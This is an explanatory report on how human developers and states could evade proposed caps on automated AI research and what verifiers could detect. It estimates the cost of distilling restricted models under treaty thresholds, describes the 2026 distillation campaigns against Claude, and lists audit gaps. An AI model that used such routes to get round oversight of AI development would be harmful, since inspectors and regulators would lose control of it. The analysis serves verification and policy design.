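# How limits on automated AI research could be evaded, and which evasions a verifier could detect

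## The three limits and how to test them for evasion

Automated AI research is work to improve AI systems that AI systems largely carry out themselves, including proposing ideas, writing code, running experiments and analysing the results. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any international agreement on the subject takes effect. The worry behind most proposals to limit such work is a feedback loop, in which better systems do better research and so produce still better systems. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) warns that this loop could lead to AI well beyond human ability within months or a few years. Both works come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which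 argues for halting frontier AI development.

Proposals for slowing automated AI research take three forms. Under a capability cap, no AI model above a stated level of ability, or younger than a stated age, may exist or do AI research. A use restriction bans the use of permitted models for stated kinds of AI research. A compute cap limits the computing power used for training, for AI research or in any one cluster of chips. Each rule needs a verifier to check compliance, who could be an inspectorate, another state, a regulator or an appointed auditor. Each also leaves evasion routes, which are ways to get the forbidden result while appearing to comply. Their cost ranges from almost nothing to the price of a building full of chips.

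### The research cycle

An AI research project runs in a loop. Someone has an idea, for instance a different way of correcting a model's errors as it learns. They write the code, try the idea in a small experiment and study the result. If the result looks good, they test the idea again in a larger run, because many ideas that do well in small experiments do poorly at scale, according to people in the industry cited by Scher. Ideas that also do well in the larger run go into the next model.

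The chips do two jobs in this loop, training and inference. Training changes a model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Inference runs a finished model to produce output. When an AI system is the researcher, it uses inference to come up with the idea, write the code and analyze the results, while most experiments and the larger run are training. A training run is usually measured by its total FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it uses. A cluster is usually measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the speed of one Nvidia H100 chip, just under 10^15 operations per second.

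Some experiments need little compute. Scher cites a 2025 study by Peter Barnett of the innovations that went into Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of them took less than eight H100-equivalents to develop, or around 10^21 FLOP. Other innovations are harder to test in small experiments because their benefit changes with the scale of training. Nobody has publicly established how far a shortage of chips holds back frontier research as a whole, and the published analyses disagree. If chips are the bottleneck, a compute cap slows every AI researcher, however capable it is. If they are not, a more capable AI researcher can make up for missing chips, and slowing research depends more on the capability cap.

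### A capability cap by age

*How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for US regulation that AI Futures Project published in August 2026, includes a concrete capability cap. Only models that finished training at least about nine months earlier could conduct or assist AI research. Companies could still train stronger models and sell access to them, but couldn't use them in their own research until the models met the age requirement.

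The age rule uses a model's age as a proxy for its ability. AI Futures Project also mentions limiting ability directly, by capping a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, but considers this more complicated. An advantage of the age rule is that it is more restrictive the faster AI improves. A nine-month-old model is nearly as good as a new one if models improve slowly, but far behind if they improve very fast. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself therefore have less reason to object. The rule delays progress without stopping it, though, because the permitted model gets a month newer every month.

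Enforcing this cap takes more than checking a model's date, because the newer models still run all day for customers. Auditors would have to look at what each one is doing and decide whether it counts as AI research, which AI Futures Project thinks "seems doable with some iteration". This form of the capability cap therefore includes a use restriction, and an evader can misrepresent either the model's age or the work it is doing. A harsher cap that bans the stronger model entirely avoids the second problem, but verifiers would then have to detect its training.

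### A use restriction: restricted research

The example for the use restriction is what Scher calls restricted research, meaning research that an international agreement prohibits because it advances AI capabilities or endangers the verification system. He leaves the exact boundary open. The draft agreement of Scher and colleagues gives it some content, though it uses the term more broadly, covering both "controlled" research, which the authorities monitor, and prohibited research. Its list has four entries:

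- better methods for training general-purpose AI, where they would significantly raise capabilities or sharply cut the computing power needed;
- methods for training across scattered sites outside monitored facilities, or for getting around the agreement's FLOP thresholds;
- advances in making AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, stays legal as long as it does not advance general abilities.

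This kind of ban covers both people and machines. When the researcher is a model, the ban is a use restriction, and the operator may run the model for nearly anything except the listed topics. To check compliance, a verifier would have to classify the content of the model's work, including users' prompts, the tools the model calls and what it writes. Scher and colleagues concede that it is much easier to verify whether someone is creating a new AI than to verify that an existing one is not doing dangerous work. They accepted this in 2025 because it was not obvious that the models of that August could advance the field much by inference alone. Writing in 2026, Scher plans for models that can advance it this way.

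How hard the ban is to check also depends on its wording. If the rule were simply "no new training", a verifier would only need to tell training from inference. Scher doubts that a realistic definition would be so easy to check. In a list like the one above, "significantly" and "sharply" are matters of judgement, and developers and inspectors will tend to judge them differently.

### Two kinds of compute cap

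Compute caps come as absolute numbers or as shares of what a company owns, and the two behave quite differently.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues sets absolute limits on training compute. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23 FLOP. Post-training includes fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on narrower data or tasks) and any further training of a model that predates the agreement. Permitted runs above 10^22 FLOP need prior approval and may use only techniques on an approved list, while smaller runs need no approval. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the 10^24 ceiling is slightly below the compute used for models that were near the frontier in August 2025. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but they use compute as a proxy because nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training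 it.

The draft also requires any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, to be kept in a declared facility under monitoring. The parties would list these clusters in a register within 120 days, renew the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP, so they would need about ten weeks to reach the post-training limit and nearly two years to reach 10^24. An owner who stays under the hardware limit could therefore break the training ban only very slowly, unless they link several clusters or training becomes much more efficient.

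The approval procedure matters as well as the thresholds. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, another version of the draft on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same FLOP limits. It treats a declared run as approved if the inspectorate does not respond within 30 days, though the inspectorate can ask for more time. The version by Scher and colleagues requires American and Chinese inspectors to be physically present and approve in writing. An overworked inspectorate could therefore let a run proceed without review under the website version, whereas it would delay the run under the version by Scher and colleagues.

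Under AI Futures Project's proposal, a frontier company would have to spend at least 70% of its computing power on inference for outside customers and at least 25% on transparent safety research. At most 5% would remain for improving capabilities, including training, experiments and running AI researchers. The safety share would start at about 5%, low enough to do little harm if a company spent all of it on capabilities, and rise as auditors learned to run the scheme. The company would have to publish the results of its safety research and, with some exceptions, the code, so that competitors would also benefit from any capability research disguised as safety research. This is meant to spare the regulator from having to tell the two apart, which the group thinks is very hard. The group's modelling still assumes some spillover from safety research into capabilities, equivalent to spending another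 5% of computing power on them. Companies would also agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on their customers' data, since otherwise the computing power reserved for customers could help train the next model.

The gap between the two forms can be large. For example, 5% of a hypothetical company's 200,000 H100-equivalents is 10,000, which at full rated speed would complete a 10^24 FLOP run in little more than a day. The share rule slows a large developer relative to its own full speed, but it sets no fixed ceiling, so a company that buys more chips gets a larger allowance.

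The three limits act at different points of the research cycle:

| Step | Work for the chips | Capability cap by age | Use restriction | Compute cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea, code, analysis | Inference | Only an older model may help | No model may work on a banned topic | Under a share rule, fewer copies of the AI researcher can run |
| Small experiment | Mostly training, on few chips | An older model must design and run it | Banned topics are off limits | Counts towards a share; usually falls below the FLOP thresholds |
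| Larger run | Training, on many chips | The new model must wait before doing research | Inspectors look for methods that banned research produced | Hits the FLOP ceiling or uses up the share |

The middle row shows why Scher and colleagues combine limits. An experiment of 10^21 FLOP is a tenth of the size at which their draft requires permission. But such experiments contribute to algorithmic progress, which by the estimate Scher and colleagues use has cut the FLOP needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year. A fixed limit on training compute weakens at the same rate unless something also slows the research.

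### What is in force

None of these limits was law when AI Futures Project published its proposals in August 2026. The group calls the proposals tentative and says it spent "the better part of a week" on them. It believes the American government could impose some form of pacing almost at once, although parts of the scheme might need an act of Congress. Shortly before, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had signed an open letter, Pacing the Frontier, asking the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing. The letter did not ask for a limit itself. Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that the political will for the draft agreement did not exist.

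Existing checks are voluntary and partial. According to AI Futures Project, many companies have begun to share information on their risks with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and METR has had employee-level access to systems at Anthropic. Many companies also run automated classifiers over their own inference traffic to catch forbidden uses. Scher thinks it would be fairly easy to add AI research to the list of forbidden uses. It would be much harder to prove to an outside inspector that the classifiers cover all the traffic.

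### Three evaders

A route that is useless to a university group may be easy for a government, so it matters who is trying to evade the limits. Scher considers three kinds of evader.

The covert state project has the most resources. His example is a secret Manhattan Project for superintelligence, with very good security and possibly its own hidden data centres. The verifier may not know the project exists, and the whole difficulty is finding it.

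A known developer would probably evade limits differently. Scher names OpenAI, DeepSeek and Prime Intellect as examples of organisations that are very good at AI development and generally obey the law. The verifier knows where they are and can negotiate inspections. Such a company is more likely to interpret a rule in its own favour than to hide a building, and a vague boundary gives it plenty of room to do so.

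Scher also considers rogue academics and poorly funded researchers, who may have ideological motives. If they make any progress, he expects it to come slowly through the work of many people, or from a new approach to AI. There would probably be fewer of them than there are researchers now. His informal guess, which he calls speculative, is that a ban with credible penalties would cut total effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level.

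The example limits differ in who might try to evade them. AI Futures Project writes mainly about American companies under American law, and for them it thinks embedded auditors and government enforcement should be enough. For an agreement between states, it wants checks built into the hardware, because a state can tamper with equipment in its own data centres and interfere with supply chains. Evidence that a limit would hold against a company is therefore weak evidence that it would hold against a state.

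### Traces

Evasion leaves three kinds of evidence. Physical traces include chips, buildings, power use and heat. Record traces appear in logs, code, accounts, invoices or model files. Human traces are what participants know and could report.

AI research leaves few physical traces compared with a weapons programme. Scher observes that chips and data centres are the only input with a notable physical footprint, and that research needs relatively few chips. Written records provide more evidence, because research is hard and researchers benefit from writing down their ideas and results. People are also a strong source of evidence for now, because the skills are rare. Scher puts the number of people who matter to frontier development in the thousands or tens of thousands, few enough for a verifier to interview a good part of them.

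Automating AI research would weaken any verification scheme that relies on whistleblowers. Before AI systems can do the research, a secret project needs both experts and chips, and every expert is a possible informant. Afterwards, according to Scher, it needs only chips. He adds that AI systems are trivial to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers, though inspectors could monitor them closely with fewer legal and moral objections.

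The value of a trace also depends on whether it comes from declared or undeclared resources. Chips, sites and workloads are declared if their owner has reported them to the verifier, and undeclared if not. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a technical proposal for recording the data that enters and leaves an AI cluster, distinguishes between checking that a declaration is correct, checking that the declared work is allowed, and preventing undeclared computing resources. The recording method supplies raw evidence for the first two tasks. Undeclared resources are outside its scope, since even a perfect record of a declared cluster contains nothing about a cluster in another building.

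### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear inspectors have faced the same division for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states keep nuclear material in peaceful use. Its *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) lists three objectives for states under comprehensive safeguards agreements: to detect diversion of declared material, undeclared production or processing at declared sites, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state. The counterparts in AI would be declared chips that their owner puts to another use, undeclared work inside a declared data centre, and an unreported cluster. The agency began paying more attention to the state as a whole in the 1990s, after undeclared material and activities were discovered at undeclared locations in some states that already had such agreements.

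The agency uses acquisition path analysis to decide where to look. The IAEA safeguards glossary defines an acquisition path as a sequence of steps by which a state could obtain one "significant quantity" of material suitable for a weapon. In the glossary's example, a state diverts declared spent fuel, reprocesses it at a declared facility without declaring the reprocessing, and converts the product to plutonium metal at an undeclared location. According to *Acquisition Path Analysis as a Collaborative Activity* (Nakao, Elgebaly and colleagues, 2014), the agency's staff gather what they know of a state's past, present and planned nuclear capabilities, map the technically plausible paths, assess each step, and estimate how long each path would take. They don't judge whether the state intends to cheat, which makes the analysis easier to apply to every state. By the end of 2022 the agency had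 used path analysis to draw up tailored approaches for 133 states, according to the IAEA's *Development of a Safeguards approach*.

The agency's quantity goal sets how much material a verifier must not miss. Its timeliness goal sets how soon the verifier must notice, based on how long a state would need to convert the material for use in a weapon, because a later alarm is of little use. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* traces these goals to an advisory group that in 1977 proposed numbers for them and for the probabilities of detection and false alarm. Discussions of AI verification tend to leave out false alarms, but a method that catches every violation and also accuses many honest companies will not stay in use for long.

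Nobody has agreed on a significant quantity for AI research, but the proposals suggest ways to define one. Training runs above 10^24 FLOP can be counted. Hidden research is harder to count, but it can be measured in time. At the historical rate, a year of research cuts the FLOP needed for a given model to about a third. Some advances come all at once. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the requirement 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. The IAEA glossary similarly distinguishes protracted diversion, in which material is removed in many small amounts, from abrupt diversion, in which it is removed in a single action, and different checks suit each.

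How quickly a verifier must detect a violation depends on how long a delay the limit is meant to provide. AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months and estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. On that estimate, a purely American limit can provide about a year of delay. An audit that uncovers a violation after twelve months may still help to punish the violator, but it comes too late to protect the delay. An international agreement meant to last decades could tolerate slower detection of slow evasions, but not of fast ones. Such time estimates are uncertain and open to bias even in the nuclear field, where the physics is settled.

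The comparison fails on accounting for nuclear material, which remains the core of the IAEA's work. Accounting works because plutonium that has left one place must be somewhere else. Ideas, code and model weights can be copied without loss, so nothing goes missing when someone takes a copy. Chip time is the closest thing AI has to a conserved quantity, since a chip can perform only so many operations in an hour and a verifier could in principle ask what each hour was used for. For everything else, a verifier has to look for signs of activity. Even with an accounting system, the IAEA offers "credible assurance" and says absolute assurance is impossible.

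### Questions for every route

Path analysis carries over to AI as a set of questions to put to each evasion route:

- What does it need in chips, money, people and access to models?
- What does it gain, measured in FLOP, in model ability or in months of progress?
- How fast does the gain arrive, compared with the time in which a verifier could react?
- What physical, record or human trace does it leave?
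- Who is in a position to see that trace: an auditor inside the company, a cloud provider, a foreign intelligence service, an employee?
- What innocent explanation fits the same trace?

The answer to the last question decides more cases than one might expect. Suppose that, under the nine-month rule, a developer's staff quietly let their newest model help with AI research. They already have everything they need, and they immediately gain up to nine months of model improvement. An embedded auditor can read the logs, which show the newest model working on the company's research code. But AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring from the rule, and each of these is a legitimate reason for the model to work on that code. The auditor therefore has a record trace but still has to find out what the work was for. Many people could explain this in a company with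 hundreds of researchers, but the auditor has far fewer people to ask if a handful of staff direct thousands of copies of a model.

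## Capability caps: building a stronger research model from permitted ones

A developer under a capability cap can move some of its forbidden model's ability into a permitted model, or improve the permitted model by other means, instead of secretly running the forbidden model on research. Copying, or distillation, means training a permitted model on the outputs of a model above the cap. Specialising means fine-tuning a permitted model on research tasks without help from a stronger model. A developer can also skip training and give the permitted model better tools or more computing power for each problem. Which of these methods are legal depends heavily on the wording of the cap.

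### How a permitted model gets better at research

Distillation trains a weaker model, the student, on the answers of a stronger one, the teacher. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described it in 2015, and companies routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. The developer first collects prompts that cover the ability it wants, such as finding the bug in a training script or planning an experiment. The teacher answers them, preferably with its reasoning written out. The developer discards bad answers, which it identifies by running the code or having a model grade the text. It then trains the student to predict the remaining answers one token (a fragment of text, often a short word) at a time. The student learns the teacher's way of working, such as how to divide a problem and what to try after a failure, without ever receiving the teacher's weights. Written-out reasoning is the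 most valuable training material because it contains these steps as well as the result.

Specialising a model works best on tasks whose results are easy to score. AI research has many of these, such as making code run faster or reducing a small model's error. The model attempts each task many times, and the developer trains it further on the attempts that scored well. Choosing which experiments are worth running is much harder to score. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, treats this "research taste" as separate from software engineering and finds less clear evidence of rapid progress in it. Specialising will probably make a model good at research engineering before it makes it good at directing research.

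Better tools usually come as a scaffold, a program around the model that lets it run code, read the errors, keep notes and try again. More inference means longer reasoning, more attempts at the same problem or more copies working in parallel. Neither changes the weights, so a verifier that checks which model is running will find the model it approved.

### What each wording of the cap forbids

AI Futures Project's suggested wording for the age rule leaves unclear how to count a model's age when a company trains it further. If age is still counted from the original date, the rule restricts almost nothing, because a company can train last year's model on the outputs of this month's model. If any further training resets the age to zero, a company gains nothing by copying its own newer model's abilities into an older one. The retrained model has to wait nine months, and by then the newer model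 is old enough to do the research itself. Resetting the age is the better reading, although it also delays harmless updates such as security fixes.

A cap on a model's score limits the result, not how the developer achieves it. Copying and specialising are both allowed as long as the model scores below the cap. If the score is a general index such as Epoch's, a model could get much better at AI research while its score barely changes. AI Futures Project suggests an index that concentrates on risky abilities such as automating AI research, which would help. Test conditions also matter, because a model that scores below the cap with one attempt and plain tools may score well above it with eight attempts and a good scaffold, even if nobody makes it underperform on purpose.

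Scher mentions a rule under which code could make up no more than 5% of a model's training data, and the finished model would have to score below a threshold on AI research benchmarks. The 5% limit would have to apply to each stage of training separately, because a stage devoted to code could be tiny compared with the total. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, so another billion tokens of code would add less than 0.01%. (Llama 3 would fail the rule anyway, since about 17% of its data was code.) Even a limit on each stage could miss part of what a student model learns. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), distilling a frontier model's general reasoning can help a student towards dangerous abilities in biology or cyber operations, even if the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. Nothing suggests that AI research would be an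 exception.

Scher's strictest option is to make AI chips run only models on an approved list. He prefers listing permitted models to listing banned ones because nobody can currently establish an upper limit on what a model can do. A distilled or fine-tuned model has new weights, so it would not be on the list. But the verifier would need proof of which model each chip is running, and the closest precedent, digital rights management for films and software, has a poor record. The method also covers only chips that the verifier already monitors.

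| Wording of the cap | Copying a stronger model | Specialising a permitted model | Better tools or more inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only models that finished training nine months ago | Forbidden if new training restarts the clock | Forbidden if new training restarts the clock | Allowed |
| Only models below a score on a general index | Allowed while the student scores below the line | Allowed, and narrow gains may barely move the score | Allowed unless the test includes them |
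| At most 5% code in training, and a low score on AI research tests | Partly forbidden; general reasoning may pass | Mostly forbidden, if the 5% applies to every stage | Allowed unless the test includes them |
| Only models on an approved list | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |

The last column shows a weakness of capability caps in general. A cap on a model's capability does not limit how much someone uses the model. A regulator needs a compute cap to limit use.

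### How much ability carries over

*DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) found that a 32-billion-parameter model improved far more from training on examples a stronger model helped produce than from learning by trial and reward. DeepSeek used its R1 reasoning model to help produce about 800,000 training examples, then fine-tuned six open models on them, ranging from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters (individual weights). The 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, and 57.2% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. R1 itself scored 79.8% and 65.9%. When DeepSeek instead trained the same starting model by trial and reward for more than 10,000 steps, it reached only 47.0% on AIME and 40.2% on LiveCodeBench.

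Muennighoff, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, needed far less material. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family on 1,000 questions, paired with reasoning written by a Google model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, the largest cluster that the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would leave unregistered. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7% to 50%, and to 56.7% when the researchers made it keep reasoning past the point where it would have stopped. The test has only 30 problems, so the last gain amounts to two more correct answers. A thousand examples are too few to teach a model much mathematics, so the fine-tuning more likely brought out ability the model already had from its original training. If so, a test before the fine-tuning would have missed that ability, which is a problem for a cap based on test scores.

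In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025) studied tasks closer to AI research than mathematics competitions are. They trained a Qwen model with only 3 billion parameters on tasks from Kaggle, a site that hosts machine learning competitions. It beat Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model running inside a scaffold, by an average of 22% over 12 tasks. But the researchers had trained the small model on the kind of task they scored it on. The experiment is decent evidence that a weak model can become very good at one narrow piece of research, but we can infer little from it about a whole research programme.

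Tools and repeated attempts can make just as large a difference. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury, Jaffe and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 75 Kaggle competitions. The same GPT-4o weights won medals in 0.8% of them with one scaffold and 8.7% with another. OpenAI's o1-preview went from 16.9% to 34.1% when it had eight attempts at each competition instead of one. The higher figure counts a competition as won if any attempt earned a medal, so a developer would also need a way to pick the best attempt. In engineering tasks, developers can often do this by measuring the results.

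These models are now old, and the public evidence on current ones is thinner. Anthropic says that distillation in its own research delivered "significant uplift" in coding, reasoning and tool use, with fewer exchanges than some Chinese companies have collected from its models, but it gives no scores. The Institute for Progress cites an estimate from American industry that stopping such copying could add about seven months to the American lead over China, which the institute puts at about eight months now. The industry wants the government's help against copying, so its estimate deserves some suspicion. If it is roughly right, copying recovers most of the progress that a nine-month age rule withholds. The institute also notes that a small student model benefits less from a large teacher model than a big student does, so the gain depends on how large a model the evader can train and run.

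### What it costs

By a standard approximation, training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on one billion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 7×10^10 × 10^9 = 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP. One H100 running at 40% of its rated speed would need roughly 300 hours, and 16 would need about 18 hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 per H100-hour, this would cost around $900.

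The draft agreement's ceiling of 10^23 FLOP for post-training is almost 240 times as high, and its threshold for prior approval is 24 times as high. DeepSeek's distillation would also have stayed under both limits. If its 800,000 examples averaged 5,000 tokens (an assumption), training the 32-billion-parameter model on them twice took about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP.

Counting only the successful run understates the effort, since a developer will usually try many data mixtures before one works. Fifty attempts at 300 H100-hours each would occupy an unregistered cluster of 16 H100s for 39 days. That is still little compute, and a short time compared with nine months.

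The chip limit is more restrictive than the FLOP limit if the student is very large. Ordinary fine-tuning needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a 70-billion-parameter model needs about 1.1 terabytes, which fits in the just under 1.3 terabytes on 16 H100s. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so fine-tuning it on a billion tokens would take about half as many FLOP as for the 70-billion-parameter model. However, it would need the memory of over 130 H100s. Methods that adjust only a small share of the weights need far less memory, so the chip limit makes fine-tuning such a model harder but doesn't prevent it.

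Answers from the teacher can cost more than the training. If a provider charges $25 per million tokens, a billion tokens cost $25,000. A company that distils its own model pays only for the computing power, and if it prepares early enough, it may not break any rule. AI Futures Project worries that companies facing a full pause would generate training data in advance to use later. A company facing a cap can do the same by having its strongest model write millions of research transcripts before the rule takes effect and training permitted models on them afterwards.

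Extra inference takes more computing power the more it is used, so eight attempts at a problem take eight times as much as one. For a developer whose whole capability budget is 5% of its computing power, this can quickly take up much of the budget, but a covert group with one important problem to solve may accept it.

### The large-scale copying of 2026

American companies say that Chinese competitors have been distilling their models for at least two years. Just Security reports that in 2024, Microsoft security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's paid interface. On February 12, 2026, OpenAI wrote to a US House committee that Chinese companies had moved on to multi-stage pipelines that combine generated data, large-scale cleaning and preference training. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese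 firms of stealing their data* quotes the letter. Google also covered distillation in a threat report that year. Anthropic has published the most detailed figures.

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers, who spread the requests over many accounts. In June, Anthropic told two US senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5 through almost 25,000 accounts, as reported in Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. By September Anthropic had named seven Chinese companies:

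| Company | Exchanges with Claude, February disclosure | Exchanges with Claude, September disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure; ran its own reseller |
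| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| SenseTime | Not named | No figure; bought transcripts from resellers |

Anthropic does not give the average length of an exchange. If each yielded 2,000 tokens of usable text, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to about 3 × 10^11 tokens. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on all of them would take 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly more than the draft agreement allows for post-training. Training the same model on MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would take about 10^22 FLOP, which is the threshold at which a developer has to ask for approval. On these assumptions, the draft's limits would affect only the largest campaigns. The counts overstate the training material, because Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly used Claude to answer their own customers and kept at least some of the answers for training.

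Anthropic noticed the campaigns by their pattern. A prompt asking for careful data analysis looks innocent on its own, but not when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations of it. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and synchronized their requests. To find out who was behind the accounts, Anthropic compared network addresses and request metadata. In Moonshot's case, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

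According to Anthropic, some of the accused companies used Claude directly for research. Alibaba used it to help build training environments and work on model architecture, Zhipu to filter training data, and SenseTime to launch and monitor training runs. Under the age rule, an outside company could buy access to a new model and use it for research, or copy it, months before the model's own maker may use it that way.

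The accused companies have said little. None of the three named in February had replied publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared, and Liu (2026), in *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?*, reported that DeepSeek had not commented on OpenAI's claims either. Alibaba did not answer a request from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The newspaper's article *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former dean of a SenseTime research institute, who calls distillation a widely adopted technique and the accusations an attempt to hold China back. Tian is right that distillation is common, but that does not address the charge of fraudulent accounts. The Chinese embassy called a similar White House accusation in April "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's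 claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*.

A joint advisory published on September 8 by the NSA, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA supports Anthropic's general claim of large-scale copying. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that the advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, five of which are also on Anthropic's list, and puts the extraction at billions of tokens over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. However, the agencies are part of a government that is competing with China, and their totals do not confirm Anthropic's count for any one company. Anthropic also has a commercial interest and uses the campaigns to argue for export controls on chips. Its disclosures contain totals and descriptions, but no logs that an outsider could check. Large-scale copying very likely took place,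 but the exact numbers rest on Anthropic's word. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that none of the disclosures measure how much China's AI sector as a whole depends on such copying.

### Defences against copying

Monitoring queries is good at detecting a campaign but much less effective at stopping it. After Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another, and at its peak the campaign reached almost 3 million exchanges a day. DeepSeek's known volume in two weeks of July was about 80 times everything Anthropic had attributed to it in February, although better detection may explain part of the increase. Anthropic now asks suspicious customers to prove their identity. Stricter checks for everyone would probably work better, but Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate that companies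 have to weigh preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to access, and that they have had "mixed success" so far. A company whose business is testing AI models may also send thousands of similar prompts.

A copier can spread its requests over several providers, so the providers can see more of the copying if they share what they observe. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have agreed to share information on distillation attempts. American antitrust law makes them cautious about this, and the Institute for Progress wants Congress to protect such cooperation explicitly.

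A provider can also change its model's outputs to make them less useful for training a copy. Claude, for example, summarises its reasoning instead of showing it in full. Several of the accused companies found ways to recover the full reasoning anyway. Anthropic has since added further protections to its newer models, but nobody outside the company has measured their effect. Even if the reasoning stayed completely hidden, the answers would still be useful for training, especially finished code and solved tasks. A provider's defences also do little for a cap if a comparable model elsewhere is easier to copy. Zhipu wanted to copy the cyber abilities of Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American company's top model, where they judged the safeguards weaker.

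All of these measures assume that the provider wants to stop the copying. When a company distils its own forbidden model into a permitted one, there are no fraudulent accounts, and nobody outside can see the queries. An auditor would have to trace where the training data came from. Scher proposes that inspectors log and review such data, run detectors for AI-written text on it and restrict which models may generate it. Methods for proving that a given set of data trained a given model need more research before anyone can rely on them. The company will also have an innocent explanation, because it routinely distils models for its customers. Distillation breaks the rule only if the company uses the resulting model for research, so the auditor has to connect the training record with the record of later use.

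Another check Scher lists is to watch for unexplained jumps in a model's ability. If computing power and research are both under control, models should stop improving, so such a jump would suggest that somebody has copied a stronger model or broken another rule. The check can only prompt an investigation, because researchers are poor at predicting how much ability a given amount of training should produce. The verifier also needs access to the model.

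For a state, stealing the weights may be more attractive than any of these methods, since a thief gets the whole model and doesn't have to train a student model. The Institute for Progress thinks that well-resourced state actors can do this today and that AI companies cannot prevent it. Scher also doubts that corporate security would withstand such an attack. The remedy is to build secure data centres, at a high but not unreasonable cost. The institute cites an estimate by RAND, a research organisation, of $37–50 million for a small one to demonstrate the concept and $277–345 million for one at enterprise scale. Until such facilities are common, a capability cap that allows a dangerous model to exist anywhere also depends on every state choosing not to steal it.

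### Open-weight models

Some developers publish their models' weights, which anyone can download, fine-tune and run on their own chips. The publisher sees no queries and cannot ban an account or withdraw the model. An evader who starts from such a model leaves behind a download record that looks like thousands of others, a few hundred H100-hours of chip use, and people who know what was done. Checking models against the approved list would detect the new model on a monitored cluster, but nothing would detect it on a small unregistered one.

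A group that evades the cap can start from a good model. The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese and open-weight models trail the frontier by around eight months. Under a nine-month age rule, a law-abiding company does its research with a frontier model about nine months old, so a rogue group that downloads the best open model begins at roughly the same level. The group can then specialise that model or train it on outputs from a newer one. The age rule therefore gives the large company hardly any advantage in models over the rogue group. The rule still has some use, because the company has vastly more chips and the rule slows down the research it does with them.

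A cap works better over time if it covers the training of stronger models and not only their use. AI Futures Project argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have weaker models to copy. The same reasoning applies to open-weight developers that train on the outputs of frontier models. Most of this benefit is lost if the strongest models stay on sale.

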